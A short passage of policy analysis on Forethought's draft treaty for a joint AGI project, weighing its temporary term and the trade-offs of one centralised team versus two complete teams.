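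Forethought's draft treaty is temporary. The members would replace it within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* also favours a temporary arrangement. An end date is better than none, but the members would be renegotiating when the project was most powerful and outsiders had the least leverage. Breaking up the project would then be difficult if one organisation had all the staff, chips and knowledge. Keeping two complete teams would make this easier, since each could carry on without the other, but it would also give thieves two targets.
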